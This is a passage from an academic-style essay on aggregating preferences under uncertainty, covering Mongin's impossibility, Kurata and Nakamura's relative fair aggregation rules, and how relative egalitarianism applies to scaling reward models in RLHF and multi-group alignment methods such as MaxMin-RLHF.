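People could also be held partly responsible for their ability. Nakamura suggests, for future work, dividing each person's utility by their ability raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no responsibility and 1 means full responsibility. With a power of one half, maximin would give Ann about 37 percent of the capital, between the quarter she gets with no responsibility and the half she gets with full responsibility. Ann would then consume about 1.10 and Bob 0.63.

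## Rules between the sum and the minimum, and disagreement about probabilities

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities in every lottery. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but people who argue about a flood barrier or an interest rate usually disagree about what will happen as well as what they want. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice covers such cases. In it, people rank acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For instance, holding a festival outdoors has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer her utility function and her subjective probabilities, called her beliefs, and she ranks acts by their expected utility under those beliefs.

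When people disagree about probabilities, we can still scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 and use their own probabilities to calculate their expected utility from each act. Society can then rank the acts by the sum of these expected utilities or by leximin. But a unanimous preference no longer has the same meaning, since people may prefer the same act only because they disagree about the probabilities.

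### Mongin's impossibility

In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's conditions conflict when people's beliefs differ. As Sprumont states the result, if society's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and society is indifferent between two acts whenever all its members are, then for most profiles society's preferences are those of a single member.

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. Society can promise Ann a prize if it rains or the same prize if it stays dry. Ann prefers the promise for rain, and Ben doesn't care whether she gets a prize, so by the Pareto principle society also prefers the promise for rain. If society values Ann's prize and maximizes expected utility, it must consider rain more likely than not. But the same argument with a prize for Ben implies that society considers rain less likely than not. Society can avoid this contradiction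 only by attaching no value to one person's prize, which makes the other person a dictator.

According to Sprumont, society can either keep Savage's axioms and sometimes override unanimous preferences, or respect unanimity and give up some of the axioms.

### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Mongin favoured overriding some unanimous preferences. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of the kind he had in mind. Act f leads to outcome a if it rains and b if it stays dry, while act g leads to c either way.

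| | Probability of rain | Utility of a, b, c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ben prefers f and Ann doesn't object, so the Pareto principle ranks f above g. But Ann likes f because she expects rain and wants a, while Ben likes it because he expects dry weather and wants b. If they shared any probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.9, both would prefer g. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity and thought society should not have to follow it.

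Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter for the comparison. If society also satisfies Savage's axioms, its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its beliefs are a weighted sum of individual beliefs.

Brandl's rule averages people's beliefs and adds their normalized utilities, giving everyone equal weight in both. In the example, society considers rain and dry weather equally likely. The sum of utilities is 1 for f and 1.7 for g, so society chooses g. Brandl's main new axiom concerns someone who was indifferent between all acts and then acquires preferences. Suppose society was indifferent between two acts, and this person's beliefs give each act the same chances of each outcome as society's beliefs did. Society must then adopt this person's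 preference between the two. This condition makes each person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. A version of Independence of Redundant Alternatives makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal. The theorem also requires continuity, that society be indifferent when everyone is, and that nobody be able to impose their beliefs on society.

Spurious unanimity can occur even when people share the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people with imprecise beliefs, who each consider a set of probabilities and may be unable to compare two acts. They find that a unanimity condition that also takes account of unexpressed opinions usually lets one person's tastes decide for everyone. They attribute this to spurious unanimity that can occur even when everyone considers the same set.

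Sprumont nevertheless thinks it dangerous to abandon the full Pareto principle. The probabilities in Savage's theory are weights inferred from choices, and they may reflect more than forecasts. He cites a case discussed by Savage and Robert Aumann, in which a man's wife is gravely ill. The man may think her death very likely but give it little weight in his choices, because nothing he could win would be worth much to him without her. Such weights can therefore differ between people without anyone being mistaken. Sprumont concedes that people often do disagree about likelihoods, and that the Pareto principle is then questionable. He thinks a satisfactory restriction of the principle would need a theory that separates forecasts from everything else the weights reflect.

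In the rest of this section, society respects the full Pareto principle. Relative egalitarianism therefore chooses f over g in Brandl's example, because (0.9, 0.9) is better than (0.9, 0.8).

### Sprumont's sum for people with different beliefs

Sprumont's 2019 article derives relative utilitarianism in this setting. Its first step shows that the Pareto principle, continuity and Independence of Inessential Expansions together restrict society to using normalized utilities. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* builds on this step. The way society combines these utilities may still depend on people's beliefs.

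Sprumont then adds Savage's axiom P2. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event does not occur, replacing that shared outcome with another must not change how society ranks the acts. With this axiom added, society ranks acts by a weighted sum of normalized utilities, whose weights may depend on people's beliefs but not on their tastes.

With equal weights, society values a prize for Ann nine times as much when it rains as when it stays dry, because Ann's probabilities are 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather. For a prize for Ben, the ratio is reversed. The rule avoids Mongin's result because it lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in this way, which Savage's full set of axioms doesn't allow.

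But P2 brings back Diamond's objection. Suppose society is indifferent between x and y but prefers a fair toss, with x on heads and y on tails, to y. Both acts give y on tails. If we replace that shared outcome with x, P2 implies that society prefers x to a toss with y on heads and x on tails. So the first toss is better than both x and y, and the second is worse than both, although everyone is indifferent between the two tosses. An egalitarian who wants to respect Diamond's judgement has to give up P2.

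### Taking the smallest of several weighted sums

Kurata and Nakamura replace P2 with milder conditions and obtain a family of rules that includes both relative utilitarianism and relative maximin. They call these relative fair aggregation rules. Each rule has a fixed set M of weight vectors. A weight vector gives every person a weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. To score an act, we compute the weighted sum of normalized utilities for every vector in M and keep the smallest:

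W(f) = the minimum, over all (μ₁, …, μₙ) in M, of μ₁U₁(f) + … + μₙUₙ(f)

If M contains a single weight vector, the score is an ordinary weighted sum, and equal weights give relative utilitarianism. If M contains every possible weight vector, one of them puts all the weight on the worst-off person, so the score is the lowest utility and the rule is relative maximin.

Between these extremes, we could require every person's weight to be at least some number m. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, m can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The weighted sum is smallest when each of them gets weight m and whoever is worst off also gets the remaining 1 − 3m, so the score is m times the sum of utilities plus (1 − 3m) times the lowest utility.

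| | Utilities of Ana, Ben, Cleo | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 1 | 2m |
| b | 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.7m |
| c | 0, 1, 0 | m |
| b with probability 10/13, c with probability 3/13 | 8/13, 7/13, 7/13 | 7/13 + m/13 |
| Fair toss between a and c | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

No other lottery scores higher than the best of these five. Ana never has less than Cleo, so the worst-off person is always Ben or Cleo. This divides the lotteries into two regions, one where Ben is worst off and one where Cleo is. Within each region the score is linear in the probabilities, so at least one of the best lotteries lies at a corner, and the table lists all the corners.

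When m is below 2/9, the best choice is the relative egalitarian lottery of b and c. Between 2/9 and 4/13, it is b with certainty. Above 4/13, it is option a, the relative utilitarian choice.

The value of m sets an exchange rate between gains for the worst-off person and gains for others. A gain for the worst-off person has weight 1 − 2m and a gain for anyone else has weight m, so at m = 2/9 the worst-off person's gain counts 2.5 times as much. Moving from b to the lottery gives Ben about 0.14, while Ana and Cleo together lose about 0.35, which is exactly 2.5 times as much. Moving from a to b gives Ben 0.4, while the others together lose 0.5. That ratio, 1.25, is the exchange rate at m = 4/13.

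Any positive m also corrects a fault of relative maximin, which can ignore a gain for somebody who isn't worst off. But even a very small m does not turn the rule into leximin. When two options have equal minimums, the rule compares their sums, and so violates Separability.

### The axioms for the whole family

Kurata and Nakamura's theorem uses Independence of Inessential Expansions, continuity and a Pareto principle that requires a strict social preference only when everyone has one. It also uses belief irrelevance, which requires that society's ranking of two certain outcomes not depend on anyone's beliefs. The two remaining axioms are new, and the May 2026 revision still presents them as the key to the theorem.

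Weak preference for mixing applies when everyone assigns an event a probability of one half. It requires an act that gives x if the event happens and y otherwise to be at least as good as x or at least as good as y. This is weaker than Diamond's judgement because it allows society to prefer the toss but doesn't require it. Relative utilitarianism therefore satisfies the axiom. A rule that used the largest weighted sum instead of the smallest would violate it, unless M had only one vector.

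Restricted certainty independence applies only when everyone has the same normalized utilities for outcomes, so that people disagree only about probabilities. It then requires that the ranking of two acts stay the same when each is mixed with the same certain outcome in the same proportion. We don't need an actual randomizing device to make the mixture, because Savage's model has so many events that we can always find one to which everyone assigns the required probability, whatever else they disagree about.

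Egalitarians can accept this version of independence. In the earlier example, b ranked above a until we mixed both with c, and the ranking reversed because c is worth 1 to Ben and 0 to Ana and Cleo. When people have the same tastes, an outcome that is certain is worth the same to everyone, so mixing it in moves all their utilities towards the same number.

The axiom does exclude ranking by the product of normalized utilities. The product for (0.3, 0.3) is 0.09, higher than the 0.08 for (0.8, 0.1). Mixing each option equally with an outcome worth 1 to both people changes the lists to (0.65, 0.65) and (0.9, 0.55), and the second now has the higher product, about 0.50 against 0.42. Two people with identical tastes can have utilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for the same act because one thinks it will probably succeed and the other thinks it will probably fail.

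The theorem states that the relative fair rules are the only ones that satisfy all six conditions. In the proof, weak preference for mixing implies that the lists at least as good as any given list form a convex set, and restricted certainty independence implies that these sets have the same shape at every level. We can describe such a set by its flat boundaries, each of which requires some weighted sum of utilities to reach a certain level. A list is in the set exactly when the smallest of these sums reaches the level. The weights that define the boundaries make up M. If we add Anonymity, M must be symmetric, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its weight vectors.

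Strengthening one of the new axioms leads to each extreme. If restricted certainty independence must hold even when tastes differ, only weighted sums with a single weight vector remain, and we no longer need to assume weak preference for mixing. This is because a sure outcome can now give people any combination of utilities, so the condition becomes full independence.

If instead the preference for mixing must hold for every event, including events whose probability people disagree about, the rule becomes relative maximin. The May 2025 version states this result without Anonymity, but the result needs that condition. A rule that always follows one person's preferences satisfies all the conditions listed in that version, because that person never ranks a mixture below both of its components.

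Relative maximin also follows from giving every individual a veto against uncertainty. When tastes coincide and at least one person prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain act, society must prefer it too. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same tastes, but an uncertain act is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben. Ben prefers any certain outcome worth more than 0.1, so society must too, and the act's score cannot exceed 0.1. Belief irrelevance extends this conclusion to lists of utilities that arise from different tastes.

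### Relative leximin without Preference for Compromise

The May 2025 version also gives axioms for relative leximin. Kurata and Nakamura keep four of the five axioms in Sprumont's theorem for lotteries: the Pareto Principle in its stronger form, Anonymity, Separability and Independence of Inessential Expansions. They replace the fifth, Preference for Compromise, with belief irrelevance and strong preference for mixing, the version that covers every event. Their theorem is that relative leximin is the only rule that satisfies all six conditions.

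Sprumont's axiom has to describe where a third option stands in everybody's ranking, while strong preference for mixing mentions only two outcomes and an event. It can serve the same purpose in the proof because, when people's beliefs can differ freely, a mixture of two outcomes can give each person any utility between those the two outcomes give. Suppose x is worth (1, 0) to Ann and Ben, y is worth (0, 1), and an act leads to x if some event happens and to y otherwise. If Ann thinks the event has probability 0.01 and Ben thinks it has probability 0.99, each expects a utility of 0.01 from the act. This is the poor compromise that was a problem for the sum, and strong preference for mixing requires society to rank it at least as high as x or y. The rest of the proof follows Sprumont's.

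The axiom as written is slightly too broad because it covers any nonempty event, including one that Ann considers certain and Ben considers impossible. An act that gives y if this event happens and x otherwise is worth (0, 0), which leximin ranks below both x and y. Leximin satisfies the axiom if we limit the axiom to events that everyone considers possible but not certain, and the proof uses only such events.

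Strong preference for mixing is also easier to defend than Preference for Compromise. The act always ends in x or y, so it would be strange for society to rank it below both. Relative utilitarianism does this when it uses each person's own beliefs, because the sum is 0.02 for the act and 1 for each outcome.

The defence does not extend to leximin, because the proof also relies on unanimity. Suppose we add an outcome z worth 0.02 to each person. Both prefer z to the act, so by the Pareto Principle society does too, and z must rank above x and y, which tie. Yet Ann and Ben agree only because each is almost sure of losing, and no shared probability would make both of them prefer z. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. Belief irrelevance then requires z to rank above x even in societies where everyone agrees on all the probabilities. Someone who sides with Mongin can therefore accept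 strong preference for mixing without accepting leximin. Brandl's rule adds utilities and still satisfies strong preference for mixing, since a society that maximizes expected utility never ranks an act below all of its possible outcomes.

### What could justify a value of m

The axioms for the whole family do not determine M. Nakamura, discussing similar rules for ability-scaled utilities, takes the weight set to express how averse the planner is to inequality. On this view, the choice of m is an ethical judgement, and the exchange rate is a natural way to elicit it. We could ask how large a loss to others would be acceptable in return for a given gain to the person with the least.

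Kurata and Nakamura's theorem keeps the population fixed, so an answer for three people does not determine the answer for a hundred. Suppose again that 99 people have Cleo's preferences and one has Ben's. If the worst-off person's gain still counts 2.5 times as much as anyone else's, society chooses a. It would choose b over a only if Ben's gain counted at least 74 times as much, and it would choose the lottery over b only if his gain counted about 116 times as much.

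We could instead set m to a fixed fraction t of an equal share, so that m = t/n. The score is then t times the average utility plus 1 − t times the lowest. If t is one half, society chooses the lottery in the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, but chooses b when there are 99 people like Cleo or a million. Copying everybody never changes the ranking, so this rule satisfies the replication invariance that egalitarians use to argue for leximin. But with a hundred people and t still at one half, a gain to the worst-off person counts 101 times as much as the same gain to anyone else. This priority also disappears when two people share the lowest utility and we can help only one of them, because the minimum stays the same.

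We can also interpret M as a set of possible answers to the question of how much each person has at stake. Kurata and Nakamura adapted restricted certainty independence from a 1989 theory by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a person who is unsure of the probabilities considers several sets of them and judges each act by its lowest expected utility. In Kurata and Nakamura's rules, people take the place of states, so we could say that society does not know how much each person's 0–1 range is worth. A minimum weight of 2/9 allows for the possibility that one person has 2.5 times as much at stake as each of the others. Evidence about how unequal stakes usually are could then help to determine m. The May 2025 version of Kurata and Nakamura's paper adds a more general rule that suits this interpretation. It allows every weight vector but penalizes less reasonable ones, so that they are less likely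 to determine the score.

Oddly, this kind of caution requires a different assumption for each option. The score for a is calculated as if Ben has the most at stake, and the score for c as if Ana or Cleo does. A planner who thinks that only one of these assumptions can be true may prefer to average over them. If the uncertainty is symmetric, averaging leads back to equal weights.

Society also cannot adjust M to the case at hand. The same set must apply to every profile, in line with Sprumont's view that society should commit to a procedure before people report their preferences, and Anonymity prevents the set from favouring anyone in particular. In the kindergarten example, one extra toy each for four children scores 4m and the cure for the fifth scores m, so the toys rank higher for every positive m. A fair toss between them scores 0.5, which is the best available score when m is below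 1/8. When m is above 1/8, society chooses the toys for certain, and the sick child loses the chance of a cure that relative egalitarianism would have given.

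## What the rule implies for AI systems trained on many people's preferences

Developers who train a language model on human feedback also have to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model it started from. When annotators want different things, the scores resolve the disagreement, even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats combining annotators' preferences as a problem of social choice.

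### How comparisons become rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator chooses x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A gap of 1 in favour of x raises its probability to 0.73, and a gap of 2 raises it to 0.88. Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

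The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that the constant can also differ for each prompt, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The zero point is no longer arbitrary if annotators rate responses on a fixed scale and developers fit the rewards to those ratings.

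The choices determine the size of the gaps, but a gap measures how consistently people choose one response, not how much better they think it is. If a group chooses x over y 88 percent of the time, the gap is 2, whether 88 percent of its members always choose x or each member chooses x 88 percent of the time. If everyone always chose x, no finite gap would be large enough to fit their choices. Annotators might almost always choose a corrected response over a copy with a spelling mistake, so the gap between those two responses could be larger than the gap between two answers to a moral question they care about far more.

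Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are derived from choices between lotteries, but annotators are never shown lotteries. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utility function up to an additive shift. This assumes that the person picks the better option more reliably as the difference in utility grows, and that the rate of this increase is known.

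If developers pool everyone's choices into one reward model, they get a different rule from relative egalitarianism. Halpern and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which data is unlimited and every response has its own score. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, the points system in Arrow's example of the four candidates. An egalitarian therefore needs a separate reward model for each person or group.

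### Why the lowest raw reward is arbitrary

Suppose group G chooses x over y 88 percent of the time, and group H chooses y over x 73 percent of the time. We can write G's rewards for x and y as 2 and 0, and H's as 0 and 1. The language model can produce x with any probability p and y otherwise. If we choose p to maximize the lower of the two groups' expected rewards, the result depends on how we write the rewards.

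| Scale | G: x, y | H: x, y | Best probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 added to H's rewards | 2, 0 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 5 subtracted from H's rewards | 2, 0 | −5, −4 | 0 |
| G's rewards doubled | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| Each group scaled from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The first three rows fit the annotators' choices equally well. Adding 5 to H's rewards makes G the worse-off group under both responses, so the model always produces x. Subtracting 5 makes H the worse-off group, and the model always produces y. In the fourth row, G chooses x 98 percent of the time. This greater consistency reduces the probability of x, because G now needs a smaller chance of x to reach any given reward. The 0–1 scale gives an even lottery between x and y in all these cases.

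Relative egalitarianism also gives an even lottery when G is much larger than H. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss a population that splits almost evenly between two responses. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, standard RLHF always produces the one with the slight majority. They instead want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. If 90 percent prefer x, standard RLHF would produce it every time, exact proportionality 90 percent of the time, and relative egalitarianism half the time.

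### People or groups

Sprumont's rule compares people, but AI researchers usually compare groups, because few annotators provide enough data to fit their own reward model. Scaling a group's rewards can give undue weight to a narrow majority. If 51 percent of a group prefer x to y, the group's fitted rewards for x and y differ by only 0.04. When these are the only two responses, the 0–1 scale stretches that gap to 1, and the rule treats the group as though all its members wanted x, with no separate weight for the other 49 percent.

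Pooled comparisons cannot show how many people are badly off. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two responses. One is worth 2 to every annotator, while the other is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. An egalitarian prefers the first, but under the Bradley–Terry formula each response wins half the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The survey cites results showing that one comparison per annotator cannot tell such cases apart. Two can be enough under mild conditions, because they show which preferences the same person holds.

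Kim and colleagues note that many methods that maximize the lowest group reward also assume that developers know each annotator's group. Choosing the groups is another ethical decision. Splitting H into two groups with identical preferences would not change the highest achievable minimum reward, but merging H into G might remove H's protection.

### Which responses set the range

A language model can produce any string of text, including threats and gibberish. If these count as acceptable, they set the bottom of nearly everyone's scale. Suppose a threatening response z has a reward of −8 for G and −1 for H. With z included, x and y are worth 1 and 0.8 to G, and 0.5 and 1 to H, on the 0–1 scale. The best lottery then produces x with probability 2/7 instead of 1/2, even though both groups rank z last. G loses influence because it dislikes threats more than H does, or perhaps only because it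 rejects them more consistently.

Developers can exclude such responses through a content policy, but the policy then affects the balance between groups even in disputes over harmless answers. They could instead set the zero of each group's scale at its average reward from the reference model. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach, with the reference model as the disagreement point, and it preserves any bias in that model. If the reference model produces x 80 percent of the time, the solution keeps that probability, because neither G nor H can gain without the other losing.

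Adding a paraphrase that everyone values exactly as much as the original doesn't change anyone's best or worst outcome, so it doesn't change the scale. But Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates can distort Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefer x to y. We add a paraphrase of y that everyone finds slightly worse than y, but that the other 40 percent still prefer to x. Now x wins 60 percent of its comparisons against both y and the paraphrase, while y wins 40 percent against x and all of them against the paraphrase, for an average of 70 percent. The group's top response changes from x to y, and scaling the rewards afterwards cannot undo this.

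### One prompt at a time, or all together

Developers must also decide whether to measure each group's range separately for every prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts each have a response x that G prefers and a response y that H prefers.

| | Reward gap on prompt 1 | Reward gap on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G, in favour of x | 4 | 1 |
| H, in favour of y | 1 | 4 |

If we scale the rewards for each prompt separately, the rule selects an even lottery on each, and each group gets half of what it could gain. If we treat the model's behaviour on both prompts as a single option, the best choice is x on the first prompt and y on the second. Each group then gets 4 of the 5 points it could gain, a scaled utility of 0.8. Sprumont's theory supports the second approach when training selects a single policy, a rule that gives the probability of every response to every prompt.

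The free constant for each prompt does not affect a group's range if we measure the range from the group's worst policy to its best. The worst policy gives the group's least preferred response to every prompt, and the best gives its favourite. The difference between their total rewards is the sum of the gaps within prompts, so the constants cancel. If we instead used the highest and lowest rewards in the data, adding 10 to G's rewards on the first prompt would increase its apparent range from 4 to 14, although none of its choices had changed.

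Combining prompts still requires gaps on different prompts to be comparable. If G answers more consistently on the first prompt, the rule will wrongly treat that prompt as mattering more to G. Scaling each prompt separately avoids this error but rules out beneficial trades across prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes how GRPO, a common training algorithm, avoids needing a common scale across prompts by sampling several responses to one prompt and standardizing their rewards within that batch.

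*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that when rewards reflect different people's preferences, such standardization biases learning towards majority preferences and those that are easier to learn. The "group" in the algorithm's name is the batch of responses, so using the algorithm does not mean that groups of people have equal influence.

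### Estimating the best and worst from data

Nobody can score every possible response, so developers have to estimate the highest and lowest rewards from a sample. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the two is about 3.1 standard deviations in a sample of 10, 5.0 in a sample of 100, and 6.5 in a sample of 1,000. The scale therefore depends on how many responses developers sample, and it doesn't settle at a fixed value as that number grows.

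Errors in the reward model add to the problem, because the highest score often belongs to a response that the model has overrated. A group with few annotators will usually have a noisier reward model and so a wider apparent range of utilities. If the group's true utility from a policy is 0.2, but errors extend the scale at each end by half the true range, its estimated utility is 0.35. The rule may then give priority to a group that is actually better off, which is especially unfortunate if the first group is a small minority.

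*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves a related result for prediction models. It measures each group's gain over a baseline as a share of the maximum gain that group could get. The bound on the error in the lowest share is inversely proportional to the smallest of these maximum gains. Halving that smallest gain doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes about four times as much data because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

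Another approach is to score each response against the others in its training batch, rather than against a minimum and maximum known in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) tests this for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper compares its method with the alternative on two pairs of objectives, and the two methods gave similar trade-offs on both, averaged over five runs.

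The batch method has a setting that controls how sharply it separates responses. At its extreme, a response's score depends only on its rank in the batch. Adding middling responses can then change the scores, which violates Sprumont's independence axiom. The scores in his Example 1 violate the axiom for the same reason, since they also depend on how many alternatives a person finds no better than the one being scored.

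### Should the model randomize?

A language model normally samples its responses, so it can carry out a lottery, but ordinary training does not produce the lottery that the rule recommends. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times an exponential function of its reward. In the example of G and H, the average rewards are 1 for x and 0.5 for y. If the reference model gives x and y equal probability, training might raise the probability of x to 62 percent. Training ten times as strong would raise it to over 99 percent.

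Without randomization, x and y tie under relative egalitarianism because each leaves one group with a utility of 0. With randomization, each user still sees only one response, and someone in H who receives x may ask the model to try again, just as Benjamin demands another coin toss. Granting such requests would let persistent users overturn the lottery's result. Developers could make the first draw binding by storing it, or draw once and give everyone the same response.

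A lottery is often unnecessary because the model can give x to users in G and y to users in H. The rule matters most when everyone must receive the same answer or when people care what others are told. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### Misreporting and other ways to set the scale

Annotators who know how the rule works may not answer honestly. If developers add up people's 0–1 utilities, an annotator can often get a result they prefer by exaggerating, reporting 1 for every outcome above some threshold and 0 for every outcome below it. Equalizing the variance of people's utilities instead removes this incentive if everybody agrees on how likely the outcomes are, but they rarely do.

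Under relative egalitarianism, exaggerating can help or hurt the person who does it. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ben's true utility from b is 0.4, and the best lottery gives him an expected utility of 7/13, or about 0.54. If he reports 0.31 instead, the rule makes c, his favourite, more likely, and his true expected utility rises to about 0.57. If he reports 0, the rule selects a fair coin toss between a and c, and his expected utility falls to 0.5. To benefit, Ben has to know roughly what the others will report.

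Another proposal from these discussions is to measure each person's gain over a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. The original proposal added the resulting utilities, but we can also maximize the lowest. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, a random dictatorship selects a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, giving them expected utilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Option b moves Ben and Cleo a tenth of the way from there to their best outcomes, and Ana four tenths of the way. No lottery moves all three more than a tenth of the way, so the rule chooses b for certain.

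With this starting point, the result also depends on how many people hold each preference. With 99 people like Cleo and one like Ben, the random dictatorship gives each of the 99 a utility of 0.99. The best lottery then selects a with a probability of about 0.97 and b otherwise, whereas relative egalitarianism never selects a. Someone who objects to giving one person so much influence could therefore keep the maximin criterion and change the zero point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the choice between Nash's product and equal normalized gains as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", and the same is true of the choice of zero point.

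### What researchers have tested

In 2024 several research teams proposed ways to train on more than one reward model. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximizes the lowest expected reward. Park and colleagues proposed a family of formulas that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum. Adding the same constant to every group's reward doesn't change how these formulas rank responses, but adding it to only one group's reward can, unless the formula is the average.

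Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *MPO* that the minimum needs normalization because, if one reward is lower than the others for every response, training ignores the others. They report that Zhong and colleagues, in work on training for several parties, subtracted each party's lowest reward. This sets each party's lowest reward to 0 but doesn't change the unit. In the first row of the table for G and H, the lowest rewards are already 0, so subtracting them would leave x's probability at 1/3.

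Wang and colleagues use a different zero point, which depends on the reference model and on the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Adding 5 to H's rewards no longer changes the result, but rescaling them still does. If the reference model is evenly divided between x and y and the penalty has strength 1, their method produces x with a probability of about 0.60. Doubling G's rewards raises this to 0.74. Giving more consistent answers now helps G, although it hurt G when we maximized the lowest raw reward.

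The method was tested on Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the three objectives. Other language models judged whether the trained model's responses were better than the reference model's. With a weak penalty, the lowest win rate across the three objectives was 46.3 percent, so the trained model lost more often than it won on that objective. With a strong penalty, the lowest win rate was 53.1 percent. MaxMin-RLHF, with rewards standardized by their mean and standard deviation, had lowest win rates of 44.6 and 46.1 percent. The results suggest that the method balances objectives better, but they don't isolate the effect of the scale, because the two methods also train the model differently.

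Two studies by the same team come closer to aggregating the preferences of different people. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as groups and trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict their answers to survey questions. Each country's reward depended on how closely the model's prediction matched that country's predicted answers. They compared combining these rewards by minimum, maximum or average with an adaptive method that gives more weight to groups with low past rewards.

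*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the tests to three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and added American demographic groups. The adaptive method improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28 percent compared with averaging, and in most configurations it had a higher average score than training on the minimum alone. The method reacts strongly to small differences in past scores. If two groups have past scores of 0.7 and 0.8, the first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27.

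These scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not normalized utilities. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, and a prediction's score is 1 minus its distance from the actual answer divided by the greatest possible distance. A country where everyone gives the first answer can score anything from 0 to 1. A country whose people are spread evenly over the four answers cannot score below 0.5, because no prediction is far from all of them. If both countries score 0.5, the first is halfway between its worst and best possible scores while the second is at its worst, yet they count as equally well off on the shared scale.

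Han and colleagues have come closest to testing relative egalitarianism's scale, though for income prediction rather than language models. Using the 2018 American Community Survey, they fitted models for pairs of groups, divided by sex or race, in all 50 states. With four possible predictors, this gave 400 cases. The two groups' possible gains were within about 25 percent of each other in only 27 percent of cases. In 26 percent, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

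In North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Han and colleagues first minimized the larger of the two groups' absolute shortfalls, each measured from the best model for that group. The result achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74 percent for white workers, which is worse than the baseline. If the possible gain is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the shortfalls are 1.74 and 1.8, so the model nearly equalized absolute shortfalls but left relative gains far apart. Maximizing the lower relative gain instead gave each group 57 percent of its possible improvement. This method also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models.

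This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because zero is a baseline rather than each group's worst acceptable outcome. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the same formula to a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator. It specifies each party's reward function directly, so it does not need to recover a scale from comparisons. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) reports the lowest and geometric mean satisfaction among populations of 12 and 100 simulated or recorded users. Its training method achieved the highest minimum in 15 of 16 settings, but this does not test the choice of scale.

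| | Zero point | Unit | Criterion | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, as Wang and colleagues ran it | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Minimum | A language model with three objectives |
| Wang and colleagues | Depends on the reference model | As fitted | Minimum | The same model and objectives |
| Srewa and colleagues | Zero of a shared metric | Unit of that metric | Average, minimum or adaptive | Small language models with many groups |
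| Han and colleagues | Baseline model | Group's largest possible gain | Minimum | Income prediction with two groups |
| Relative egalitarianism | Worst acceptable outcome | Full range | Leximin | No known test |

No one appears to have trained a language model by relative leximin. Han and colleagues define a leximin version of their method for three or more groups but leave computing it efficiently to future work. Their two-group tests could not show what the tie-breaking adds, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is already Pareto efficient with two groups.

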